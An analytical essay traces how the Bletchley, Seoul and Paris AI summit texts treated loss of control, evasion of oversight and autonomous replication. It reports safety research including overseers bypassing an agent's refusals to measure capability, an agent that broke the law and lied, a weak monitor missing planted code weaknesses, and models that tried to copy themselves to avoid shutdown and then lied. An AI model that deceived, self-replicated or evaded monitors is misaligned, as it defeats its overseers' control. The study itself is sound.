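Two of the demonstrations at Bletchley show that researchers have to test for ability and inclination in different ways. To find out what agents could do, Kinniment and colleagues at the testing organisation METR built four agents from 2023 models and gave them 12 tasks. In one task, the agent had to obtain a volunteer student's university login with a fake email. The agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions, because its developer had trained it to turn down unethical requests. The overseers replaced each refusal with a line in which the model agreed to make a plan, then let it continue. This was the right method for measuring ability, but it deliberately discarded the evidence about inclination. Apollo Research tested inclination with its trading agent. Nobody instructed the agent to break the law or lie, and the result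 of interest was how often it did so anyway.

The word "or" makes paragraph 1.4 broader than most scientific accounts. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that the usual loss-of-control scenarios require both systems with abilities that can undermine human control and the use of those abilities, whether by design or through unintended behaviour. Under the ministers' wording, either is enough for a severe risk. A perfectly obedient model that is very good at hiding from its overseers would therefore count as a severe risk, with good reason, since someone who stole it could order it to hide. Shevlane and colleagues recommended a similar rule of thumb, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned.

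The case for counting a propensity alone is weaker, because a model that constantly tries to escape but always fails is not much of a danger today. Its attempts are still a bad sign for its successor, and a government that counted only capabilities would have no reason to take notice until the successor arrived.

The ministers did not use the word "propensities" consistently. They included it in paragraph 1.2 among the criteria for assessing any frontier model. Near the end of the statement, where they planned to propose severe-risk thresholds before the next summit in Paris, they intended to define dangerous "capabilities" but did not mention propensities. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* also dropped the word when summarising paragraph 1.4 for the press, and mentioned only a "potential frontier AI capability". That wording makes evading oversight sound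 like another dangerous skill, such as chemistry. The Independent came closer to the original when it wrote of the technology "attempting" to evade oversight.

A practical reason for preferring capabilities may be that propensities are harder to establish, because a model might behave well only when someone is watching. Shevlane and colleagues include among their dangerous capabilities a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained, evaluated or used, and to act differently in each case. A model is unlikely to pass a chemistry exam by accident, but it may pass a test of obedience only because it recognised the test.

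### What changed after Bletchley

The Bletchley phrase "issues of control" was broad enough to cover both the tax office's mistaken chatbot and the server agent that copied itself beyond its engineers' reach. Only the server agent fits paragraph 1.4, as a clear example of replication without approval. The chatbot was wrong, but it did not evade anyone, and officials switched it off without difficulty. A government worried mainly about faulty public services could read that concern into the Bletchley text, but not easily into the Seoul statement.

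The Seoul wording is also close to a sentence that was dropped from the Bletchley draft of 16 October 2023, which said that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The ministers mentioned reduced control but did not restore the claim about what systems seek. "Propensity" conveys part of that claim more cautiously, since one can observe that a system tends to do something without deciding whether it wants to.

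The ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of models with highly advanced agentic capabilities, meaning models that are very good at carrying out tasks by themselves. The word "misalignment" is new, but the statement doesn't define it. The statement also drops Bletchley's "alignment with human intent", the only indication in either text of what an AI system should be aligned with, so it is vaguer than Bletchley on this point. A specialist will probably assume that misalignment means departing from what developers or users intended, but somebody else could take it to mean departing from national values or the law.

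The ministers also dropped the Bletchley warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and used "severe" throughout, which is a weaker description of the worst outcome. However, they applied "severe" directly to the evasion of human oversight. The Bletchley signatories had applied "catastrophic" to the models' capabilities in general, so readers had to infer that it covered loss of control.

Another advantage of naming behaviours was that governments did not have to agree on a definition of loss of control. It is much easier to agree that a system has copied itself without permission than to agree that people have lost control of it. Researchers still lacked a common definition about eighteen months later. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report on how governments and companies could prepare for the risk, concluded that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries provided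 enough support for a clear, common one (*The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025).

### The hedges

In paragraph 1.4, the ministers hedge their main claim twice, saying that severe risks "could" come from a "potential" capability or propensity to evade human oversight. They use the same two words about chemical and biological weapons in paragraph 1.3, so the words do not show that they take evasion less seriously. But in 1.4 they also "note the importance of gathering further empirical data" on the risks from highly agentic models, and they make no such request in 1.3. Near the end of the statement, they ask again for more data, this time on "certain risks" that they do not name.

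This caution matched the science at the time. Bengio and colleagues reported broad agreement among experts that the AI systems of early 2024 were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. Experts disagreed sharply about future systems. Some found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. There was no accepted method for estimating its likelihood. Bengio and colleagues also noted that permanently losing control of a system would not necessarily be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

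Kinniment and colleagues' results supported the same conclusion. Their four agents completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks, such as finding a password in a file system. The agent that tried to steal the student's login looked up a different person with the same name. The team thought these tasks were considerably easier than surviving in the wild, so they judged the agents far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. However, they said their tests could not rule out this capability in the next generation of models.

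*ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, cites later work by Pan and colleagues, which found that 11 of 32 systems could already replicate themselves. Self-replication is only part of what Kinniment and colleagues meant, since a program that can copy itself may still be unable to earn money or find its own computers. But the finding shows that researchers could test what the ministers had named, which they could never do with "issues of control".

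The ministers did not make action wait for the evidence. They noted the need for data "at the same time as" they acknowledged the necessity of prevention, and "necessity" is a strong word in a text like this. Their proposal is less impressive. Governments would work with developers on "appropriate safeguards, such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight", but the system described in this paragraph of the statement can evade human oversight, so people may not notice a reason to switch it off.

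Another Bletchley demonstration illustrates the problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had a capable model write code with deliberate weaknesses and a less capable model check it. The checker missed the weaknesses about half the time. AISI presented this as a simple proof of concept and concluded that monitoring powerful systems might become harder as they improved.

The weapons paragraph has firmer support. In it, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution, all of which existed long before the summit. Paragraph 1.4, on systems that evade oversight, cites no treaty or law. Helping a terrorist make nerve gas would be illegal without the Seoul statement, but the governments' shared position on systems that evade oversight depends on it.

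Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported that the statement "lacked specificity". That is fair as a comment on what governments would do, because the ministers set no limit and did not say how much evasion would be too much, but it is unfair to paragraph 1.4's description of the danger. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* described a stronger agreement than the ministers had made. Under the heading of red lines, it said that 28 partners had agreed there were capabilities that frontier models "should not exhibit without appropriate mitigations". The ministers had only recognised that certain capabilities could pose severe risks and planned to work out where the thresholds lay.

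### Where the wording came from

The published records discussed here include no draft of the Seoul statement, so the history of paragraph 1.4 has to be inferred from its unusually close resemblances to earlier documents.

Most of the statement's vocabulary was in print a year before the summit. Shevlane and 20 co-authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote about risks from "the misuse or misalignment of general-purpose models". They distinguished capability from propensity and mentioned abilities that would help a misaligned system in "evading human oversight". The term "autonomous replication and adaptation" came from Kinniment and colleagues.

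Governments had also begun to use similar words. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 included the evasion of "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" in its definition of the most powerful models. The think tank CNAS (2023) quoted this passage, and its vice president Paul Scharre called the risks in the definition "somewhat speculative", although he saw early signs of the relevant abilities in existing models. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). AISI's testing programme of February 2024 covered whether systems could copy themselves online and whether they could persuade or deceive humans.

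The qualifier about human approval comes from a different source, a set of red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The red line on replication, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance".

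| Words in paragraph 1.4 | Earlier wording | Where |
|---|---|---|
| "capability or propensity" | Whether a model is "capable" of extreme harm and has the "propensity" to cause it | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 |
| "evade human oversight" | "evading human oversight" | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 |
| | "evasion of human control or oversight" | US executive order, October 2023 |
| "safeguard circumvention" | Threats that could "circumvent safeguards" | AISI, February 2024 |
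| "manipulation and deception" | "manipulation and deception" | Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 |
| "autonomous replication and adaptation" | "autonomous replication and adaptation" | Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 |
| "without explicit human approval or permission" | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | IDAIS, March 2024 |
| "misuse or misalignment" | "misuse or misalignment" | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 |

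AISI is the most likely channel between these documents and the ministers. Ian Hogarth, its chair, reported in February 2024 that members of his team had already visited Seoul twice that year to begin preparing the summit with the South Korean government (Hogarth, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Jade Leung, one of Shevlane's co-authors, had joined AISI from OpenAI. Two days before the ministers agreed their text, AISI (2024) published tests of whether leading models could act as agents in ways that people might find difficult to control. AISI staff knew the vocabulary used in paragraph 1.4 and had the opportunity to draft it, but this evidence does not prove that they did.

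The interim scientific report probably had less influence on the statement's wording. It lists the ability to "autonomously replicate and adapt" among the capabilities that could increase the risk of losing control, and it classes loss of control as a malfunction, separately from malicious use. But the report came out only that month, and its scientists drew on the same small circle of people. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote the Shevlane paper, and Paul Christiano, a senior adviser, co-wrote both the Shevlane and Kinniment papers. The ministers only "note" the report's publication, though they resolved to work on later editions.

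Company safety frameworks are harder to connect with particular words in the statement. According to *ANCHOR*, Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and a framework from METR set criteria for when AI systems pose unacceptable risks. These frameworks are a plausible source for the idea of a threshold, but the research papers are much closer matches for the names of the behaviours.

### What the leaders agreed the day before

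On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU had agreed two texts at a virtual session, neither of which contains loss-of-control language. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) refers to a "broad range of risks from AI" and to the particular responsibility of organisations that develop frontier AI, but does not describe how a system could go wrong. Its closest reference to oversight is to "supervisory bodies", which are institutions.

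The annex concerns cooperation between scientists, so it might have been a natural place to discuss loss of control. Under the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders would share information about models' "capabilities, limitations, and risks" and monitor safety incidents. The verb "align" appears once, in reference to the leaders' own policies.

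All ten countries and the EU, which had signed the leaders' vaguer texts, also endorsed the ministers' more specific statement the next day, so leaving the idea out of the earlier texts does not show that the leaders rejected it. The leaders' declaration is a short text about principles and institutions, and it also leaves out biological weapons. Neither the declaration nor the ministers' statement had legal force.

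Dividing the outcome between a leaders' declaration and a ministerial statement made the loss-of-control language less visible. A president or prime minister who signs a warning has some personal stake in it, and journalists tend to quote the leaders' text. In Seoul, no head of government signed a statement that an AI system might evade human oversight. The subject received its fullest treatment in the ministerial statement, so anyone who treats the Seoul Declaration as the summit's only outcome will wrongly conclude that it had already disappeared by May 2024.

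The paragraph is also surprising given the summit's agenda. South Korea had added innovation and inclusivity to safety, and in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson saw some merit in the complaint that this diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. Yet the ministers wrote about loss of control in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley, which was devoted to safety alone, so a broader agenda does not by itself exclude the subject.

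### Who signed, and who did not

Twenty-five countries and the EU endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed only the Bletchley Declaration. Mexico and New Zealand were new at Seoul, though New Zealand later joined the Bletchley Declaration too.

Few countries, if any, therefore declined to sign because of the more specific wording. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all accepted it, which makes it hard to describe paragraph 1.4 as a concern of only a few rich countries. All five countries whose position changed had nominated experts, including Yi Zeng for China, to the panel that advised on the interim scientific report. Ireland's absence may mean little, because it belongs to the EU, which signed, but no official explanation is available for either Ireland or Brazil.

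China's absence from the list of signatories is the important one. Its government had accepted "issues of control" six months earlier but did not join the United States and the UK in supporting the new text. According to the British press release, representatives of China's government, companies and universities took part in person and "engaged" in the ministers' discussions on safety. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent both reported that China attended but did not join the agreement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement, but if it meant this one, the official list of signatories contradicts it.

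None of these accounts gives a reason for China's absence from the ministerial statement. CSIS reports that China was invited only to the ministerial meeting, which explains why it is missing from the leaders' declaration but not why it stayed out of a text agreed at a meeting it attended. The reason cannot be inferred from the statement's text either. A government that declines to sign 19 paragraphs may object to one of them, to how the hosts ran the negotiation, or to joining a follow-up to a declaration from which it was excluded the day before.

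There is some evidence against the simplest theory, that Beijing disliked the control language. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the IDAIS scientists presented their red lines in March 2024. Those red lines were stricter than anything in paragraph 1.4, since they would have prohibited developing systems that could replicate autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The account comes from supporters of the proposal, and being polite to visiting scientists is much easier than signing a text with Washington. Still, it is the only direct evidence here of how Chinese officials reacted to this kind of wording in the months before Seoul.

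## The Paris Statement, February 2025

The third AI summit ended in Paris on 11 February 2025, and the French president's office published the agreed text the same day. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six paragraphs and fewer than 800 words, and no paragraph is about loss of control. Less than nine months earlier, ministers in Seoul had described how an AI model might deceive its overseers or copy itself without permission. Of the 27 countries that had endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 signed the Paris text, but the United States and the UK did not.

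### What a word search finds

Because the Seoul statement never uses the word "control", the table covers the main terms from both earlier texts.

| Term | At Bletchley or in Seoul | In Paris |
|---|---|---|
| "control" | "issues of control" (Bletchley) | Absent |
| "oversight" | "evade human oversight" (Seoul) | Absent |
| "misalignment" | "misuse or misalignment" (Seoul) | Absent |
| "align", "alignment" | "alignment with human intent" (Bletchley) | Twice, about governance efforts and the signatories' own actions |
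| "frontier" | Frontier AI (both) | Absent |
| "catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (Bletchley) | Absent |
| "severe" | Severe risks from frontier models (Seoul) | Absent |
| "threshold" | Thresholds of severe risk (Seoul) | Absent |
| "risks" | "Substantial risks" (Bletchley) | Once, about "information integrity" |

The statement, which is short enough to read in full, also contains no paraphrase of loss-of-control language. The words "unintended", "autonomous", "deception" and "evade" do not occur. The closest term is "human-centric", one of the qualities the signatories want AI to have. It is unlikely to be a substitute for control language, because the Bletchley signatories used both "human-centric" and "issues of control".

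The statement uses "align" twice, both times about the work of governments and international bodies rather than what an AI system pursues. In paragraph 4 the signatories want to "align on-going governance efforts" so that international bodies do not duplicate each other's work. In paragraph 6 they promise actions "aligned with a sustainable and inclusive AI", which makes a kind of AI the standard for governments' actions. At Bletchley, alignment meant that an AI system matched what people intended.

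The signatories mention risks only in paragraph 5, where they "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". Information integrity means that people can rely on the information they receive, and fabricated news footage, for example, can undermine it. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the reference but warned that the signatories had not committed to any concrete measures.

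Besides dropping loss of control, the Paris statement omits the words "misuse", "weapons" and "cybersecurity", although each of those subjects appeared in the earlier texts. Severe risks from advanced models disappeared as a whole category, including those that had never been controversial, so the text is no evidence that governments objected to loss-of-control language in particular.

### What the statement covers instead

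The signatories affirmed six priorities. They wanted to reduce digital divides by making AI more accessible, and to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also wanted innovation without a few companies dominating the market, good effects on work, AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet", and more international cooperation on governance. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

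Three projects are supposed to deliver on these priorities. The largest is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", founded by Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. It would support shared digital resources and help countries with data, computing power, training and finance. The list of things it would support also includes "audit", the only word in the statement that suggests anyone examining how an AI system works. The signatories did not specify who would audit what. When the Italian government voted for the statement, it reserved its decision on joining the platform on the grounds that "there are not enough details about it available", according to the Council of the European Union.

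The second project is an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency. The signatories only welcomed it, but it is the easiest of the three to check. The website Climate Action reported that the agency's head, Fatih Birol, announced a launch date of 10 April and promised worldwide data on AI's electricity needs. The third project is a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The signatories only "recognize the need" for better shared knowledge, and they named neither a date nor an organisation to run the network.

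Governments in Paris created or encouraged new bodies to gather evidence on electricity and employment, but none on whether people could lose control of AI systems, even though the ministers in Seoul had wanted more data on highly agentic models.

The Paris signatories did not mention the International AI Safety Report, although its first full edition had come out in January 2025 and ministers in Seoul had noted the interim version. They instead reaffirmed their commitment to set up a scientific panel on AI under the United Nations.

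### Safety in general terms

"Safe" appears twice in the statement, both times in a list of approving adjectives, and is too general to count as control language. In paragraph 4 the signatories call for "a global reflection" on AI governance that would include safety, sustainable development, innovation, international law, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. Safety comes first in that list, but a reflection is among the weakest measures governments can call for.

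Paragraph 5 is the only one mainly about safety. In its first sentence, the signatories make the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". Internet companies use the same capitalized phrase for the teams that deal with fraud and abusive content on their platforms, and the paragraph's last sentence, on information integrity and transparency, fits that meaning well. The sentence in between is about AI safety in the sense used at the earlier summits. In it, the signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, which they call "essential" to cooperation on AI safety, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there".

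In this sentence, the signatories commended the role of the summits without endorsing again what governments had agreed at them, although a defender of the text could argue that it keeps the earlier wording alive without repeating it. One paragraph earlier, the signatories "reaffirmed their commitment" to a global dialogue on AI governance under the UN's Global Digital Compact, and they could have reaffirmed the Bletchley Declaration in the same way. They may not have done so because many of the countries in Paris had never endorsed either earlier summit text, whereas the UN General Assembly had adopted the Compact. They could still have written that those who had endorsed the earlier declarations stood by them.

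The Paris statement uses the weak verb "note" for the most concrete result of the earlier summits, the AI companies' promises in Seoul to develop safety frameworks, which are plans for handling dangerous capabilities in their own models. The leaders in Seoul had also only noted those promises, but the companies had made them that same day. By the Paris summit, governments had nearly nine months of the companies' conduct to assess, and they made no comment on it.

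The Paris summit was also the deadline that ministers in Seoul, including France's, had set for proposing thresholds of severe risk. The Paris signatories presented no thresholds, did not explain why, and did not set a new date. Governments may have continued this work elsewhere, but the declarations do not record it.

### Who signed, and how many

Counts of the signatories range from 60 to 73, depending on the source. The highest comes from the Élysée's list, which has 73 numbered entries because it includes organisations, among them the UN, the French university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The first 58 entries are countries, but Estonia is listed twice, as numbers 15 and 16, so the list has only 57 countries.

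MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025) reported on the same day that 58 of about 100 participating countries had signed, along with the EU and the African Union. The copy of the statement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) also names 58 countries. It lists Estonia once and includes Cambodia, which the Élysée's list omits. The EU and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60 signatories.

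Other totals are slightly higher:

- CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs";
- Reporters Without Borders counted 62 signatories;
- Climate Action counted 63, consisting of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission;
- HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64.

The most likely explanation is that the list grew. The Élysée said on the last day of the summit that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). If all four totals include the EU and the African Union Commission, they correspond to 59, 60, 61 and 62 countries, which fits a list that countries joined one at a time. But some of the differences may be mistakes. Someone could easily have read "61 signatories" as "61 countries" and then added the two blocs a second time. The safest figure is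 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, because it comes with a complete list of names.

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit, 22 signed the Paris statement. The six that did not were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the United States. The same six were also the only Seoul signatories missing from the Paris list. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text but not the Seoul one, all signed in Paris.

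Thirty-four countries signed in Paris without having joined either earlier text at its summit. Of these, 21 belong to the EU, which had endorsed both texts on behalf of the bloc. Only the other 13 were entirely new, including Armenia, Norway, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand.

Most governments that had accepted control language in 2023 or 2024 therefore also accepted a text without it in 2025. A change in participants cannot fully explain the omission. The 13 newcomers might have objected to stronger wording, but 22 Bletchley signatories could have insisted on keeping at least the Bletchley phrase, and they either did not try or did not succeed.

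### From the French plan to the leaked draft

More is known about the drafting of the Paris text than about that of either predecessor, although much of the evidence comes from leaks and internal EU documents.

| Date | Version | What is known of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | French note to EU ministers | Topics and planned results of the summit |
| By 13 December 2024 | Draft closing statement | A new forum on AI governance, with contributions from the safety institutes |
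| Undated, before 30 January 2025 | Early draft | A promise of "clear monitoring" |
| 14 and 21 January | Drafts for EU delegations | Dates only |
| 30 January | Leaked draft | Full text, nearly identical to the final one |
| 31 January | Draft for EU delegations | Probably the leaked draft |
| 4 February | "Final version" for EU approval | Probably the same as the copy of 7 February, apart from the title |
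| 7 February | EU copy | Full text, with one different sentence |
| 11 February | Published statement | Full text |

France had chosen the summit's subjects by November. In a note to EU ministers, the French foreign ministry proposed three main results: a platform for open and inclusive AI, more sustainable AI, and clearer global governance. All three are in the final statement. The note also lists "legitimate risks and concerns", namely misinformation, discrimination through bias, citizens' rights, malicious use, lack of transparency and a widening digital divide. The list does not include loss of control. The final statement does not mention malicious use either, so loss of control was not the only danger discussed by governments since Bletchley that the drafters left out.

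The first known draft was more ambitious than the final statement. In *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*, Hersey (2024) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that governments expected to reach an international consensus on AI governance and create a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the international network of AI safety institutes. The published text does not mention such a forum and refers instead to the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel.

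A quotation in the AI Action Summit's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), a set of promises by companies, probably comes from another early version of the statement and seems never to have been updated. The pledge attributes it to the summit's declaration, but it begins "Fast progress of AI technologies represents a major paradigm shift", where the published statement has "Rapid development". The French note of November, which refers to "the rapid progress of artificial intelligence", is closer to the pledge's version than to the final one. In the quoted passage, the signatories also undertake to protect "human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment" and to promote social justice, commitments that are absent from the final opening paragraph.

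That fits the latest drafts from the start of February. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported that governments were again scaling back their ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. The drafts also gave the UN more prominence and the OECD less. The drafters were therefore weakening the text throughout, on subjects that France had put at the centre of the summit as well as on safety.

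The statement was almost finished by 30 January. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reproduced a complete draft with that date and quoted critics who found it empty. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) also mentioned complaints that a leaked draft was vague. The published statement differs from the draft only in changing "XX countries" to "over 100 countries" and adding three footnotes and the list of signatories.

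This draft is probably the version that the European Commission showed to EU delegations on 31 January. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2025) for that meeting went out on 28 January with the remark "Doc to follow", so delegations did not yet have the document, and a draft from 30 January would have arrived just in time. A Council file in the Austrian parliament's register also lists a draft statement and Austrian comments on it, both from 31 January.

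### Monitoring and the safety institutes

The clearest evidence that drafters weakened the safety passages comes from Hersey's post-summit article, *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (2025). Hersey quotes an early draft that included the sentence "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved on the voluntary commitments". In the final text this became "we note the voluntary commitments launched there".

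The verb went from one of the strongest used in a declaration to the weakest, but the loss of "monitoring" matters more. If the sentence had survived, somebody at the next summit could have asked which companies had published their safety frameworks. The sentence does not specify who would do the monitoring or how often, so governments could still have done very little, but they would have had to explain why.

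Monitoring would also have indirectly brought back some of the missing subjects, which the final wording does not require anyone to discuss. A government cannot report on how companies manage dangerous capabilities without discussing which capabilities are dangerous.

Hersey also found that the drafters had dropped any mention of the work of the network of AI safety institutes. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the network's members intended to discuss priorities and a roadmap "toward the forthcoming AI Action Summit" in Paris, and had agreed to work on methods for testing advanced models. A sentence about the network would have tied the statement to the public bodies doing such tests, though it would not have been loss-of-control language.

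It is less clear that the drafters removed the institutes because of their work. In the December draft, the network appears as one of three contributors to the planned governance forum. Once the drafters dropped the forum, they no longer had that reason to mention its contributors. They kept the OECD in a general list of existing initiatives but left out the network. The change to the monitoring sentence is better evidence of a deliberate retreat on safety, because the drafters kept its subject but removed the promise.

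Both changes happened before the leak, since the draft of 30 January has "we note" and does not mention the institutes.

### The sentence that changed back

One sentence in paragraph 4 of the published statement seems to have reverted to an earlier draft. In both the leaked draft of 30 January and the published statement, the signatories "take notes of efforts and discussions" in the international forums that deal with AI governance. The copy sent to EU delegations between the two, Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) of 7 February, has a different sentence: "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance."

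The summit's working group on governance included 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, and met over seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes how the group mapped the areas that AI governance should cover, to find gaps and overlaps. The group then compiled a review of existing initiatives from what the organisations involved had declared about their own work. The rapporteurs could not verify those declarations, so they decided not to publish the review.

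The dates make most sense if the sentence changed twice. According to the Council of the European Union, the version of 4 February took account of comments from EU delegations. It probably already contained the mapping sentence, because the Council described the copy of 7 February as having only "a minor update in the title". The hosts would then have put the January sentence back before publication, possibly because journalists might have asked to see a mapping that the signatories boasted about, but the resulting review was not public.

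It is also possible that two versions circulated at the same time and that the EU's copy was never updated to match the other. The January draft and the published statement both contain the mistake "take notes of" instead of "take note of", which suggests that the hosts reused the January sentence rather than writing a new one. This fits either explanation.

The "minor update in the title" may have been the footnote that limits the statement to civil uses, because the footnote's number is attached to the first word of the title. If so, the change was more significant than "minor" suggests. The footnote does not appear in Transformer's copy of the January draft, though it could have been lost when the text was put online.

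EU governments therefore probably approved a slightly different text from the one the summit published. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked them to answer yes or no to the 4 February version. Neither version of the changed sentence concerns risk, so the difference does not affect the history of loss-of-control language.

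### Whether an earlier draft mentioned control

The statement already lacked control language on 30 January, eleven days before the summit opened, so nobody can have traded it away during the summit or in the last round of EU approval. The refusals to sign also came too late to have caused the omission, although the expectation of a refusal could have influenced the drafters earlier.

It is less certain whether drafts from before 30 January mentioned loss of control. The drafts that the Commission presented on 14 and 21 January could settle the question, but the only public evidence about the early versions is a few quoted sentences and some short descriptions, none of which contain control language. The drafters weakened other safety passages during this period, so they could also have cut a sentence on loss of control.

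More likely, the drafts never contained a sentence about loss of control. France had left loss of control out of its list of risks in November, before the first known draft. Hersey's article after the summit also suggests this. He was looking for signs that governments had retreated on safety and had an early draft to compare with the final text. His examples were the monitoring promise and the safety institutes. He did not mention a deleted warning about AI systems escaping human control, which would have been a much better example. He also described the early draft's safety language as only "a modest mention". This is an inference from what a reporter did not write, and it applies only to the draft he saw. If it is right, no government had to demand the removal of control language in Paris, because the hosts had not put it in.

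## Why the Paris text left out loss of control

The best-supported explanation is that the French hosts did not want the Paris Statement to mention loss of control and had stopped treating it as a priority long before the negotiations began. Commentators have also suggested that the new US administration forced the subject out, that about 100 countries could never have agreed on it, or that governments left it to the International AI Safety Report. These suggestions better explain why no other government put the subject back in.

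### What the French organisers wanted

In early 2024, President Emmanuel Macron asked Anne Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI, to organise the summit as his special envoy. She was then finishing work as co-chair of the government's French Artificial Intelligence Commission. Its report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), came out in March, eleven months before the summit. According to Pouget's *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024), the report largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype.

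The commission suspected that talk of extreme risk helped the companies already in the lead. Governments that fear powerful models impose rules on whoever builds them, which makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market. The companies best able to cope with the rules are mostly American, so a policy meant to make AI safer could leave a few firms in control of it. The commission's example was a requirement that American computing providers tell the US government when foreigners use their machines to train powerful models. It saw this as a way to slow down foreign AI, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American dominance. Pouget points out that American AI companies had to report to their government too, but this does not seem to have changed the commission's view. The commission thought governments should worry about concentration of power, disruption to jobs, and the loss of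 languages and cultures.

In July 2024, Bouverot explained the summit's change of name on the Washington AI Network podcast (*Episode 25*, 2024). She said the word "safety" "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and holds people back, and that after two summits governments had to show they were "not just meeting to meet". Her main goal was to give people in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and the less advanced parts of Europe access to computing power, data and training, so that AI would not be a conversation "for the happy few". She doubted that a summit about frontier models would mean much to ordinary citizens, and preferred to talk about detecting cancers.

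She also argued that the danger of AI depends on where people use it. Chatbots were "not critical systems", she said, because losing access to one is annoying but does not delay a flight. On this view, governments should look at particular uses, such as aviation, and apply the kind of procedures those industries already have. This is sensible advice for a model that gives wrong answers, but it fits loss of control much less well, because the ministers in Seoul had attributed that risk to a model's own capability or propensity to evade oversight. For example, an agent that copies itself to a rented server is a problem even if it has never been used in a critical industry.

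In an interview shortly before the summit, Bouverot said of loss of control, "There's no evidence of that risk today". She described the period around Bletchley as "a bit of a science fiction moment". On 5 February 2025 she told French members of parliament that the more people understand and try AI, the more they see it as a concrete tool and not science fiction, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025).

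These remarks are milder than the view often attributed to her, that catastrophic risk is just science fiction. The messaging at the summit was blunter. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction" in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

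Scientists broadly agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control, so her statement about the evidence is defensible if the emphasis falls on "today". But in December 2024, Apollo Research had reported that some leading models tried to copy themselves to a new server when a fictional scenario threatened them with shutdown. The attempts failed, and the models sometimes lied about them afterwards. A staged test is weak evidence about real use, but it is some evidence of the propensity that ministers had named in Seoul.

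France also had commercial reasons to play down frontier risks. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recalls that France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers should regulate themselves. In between, ChatGPT had appeared and the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and Macron's former digital minister, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

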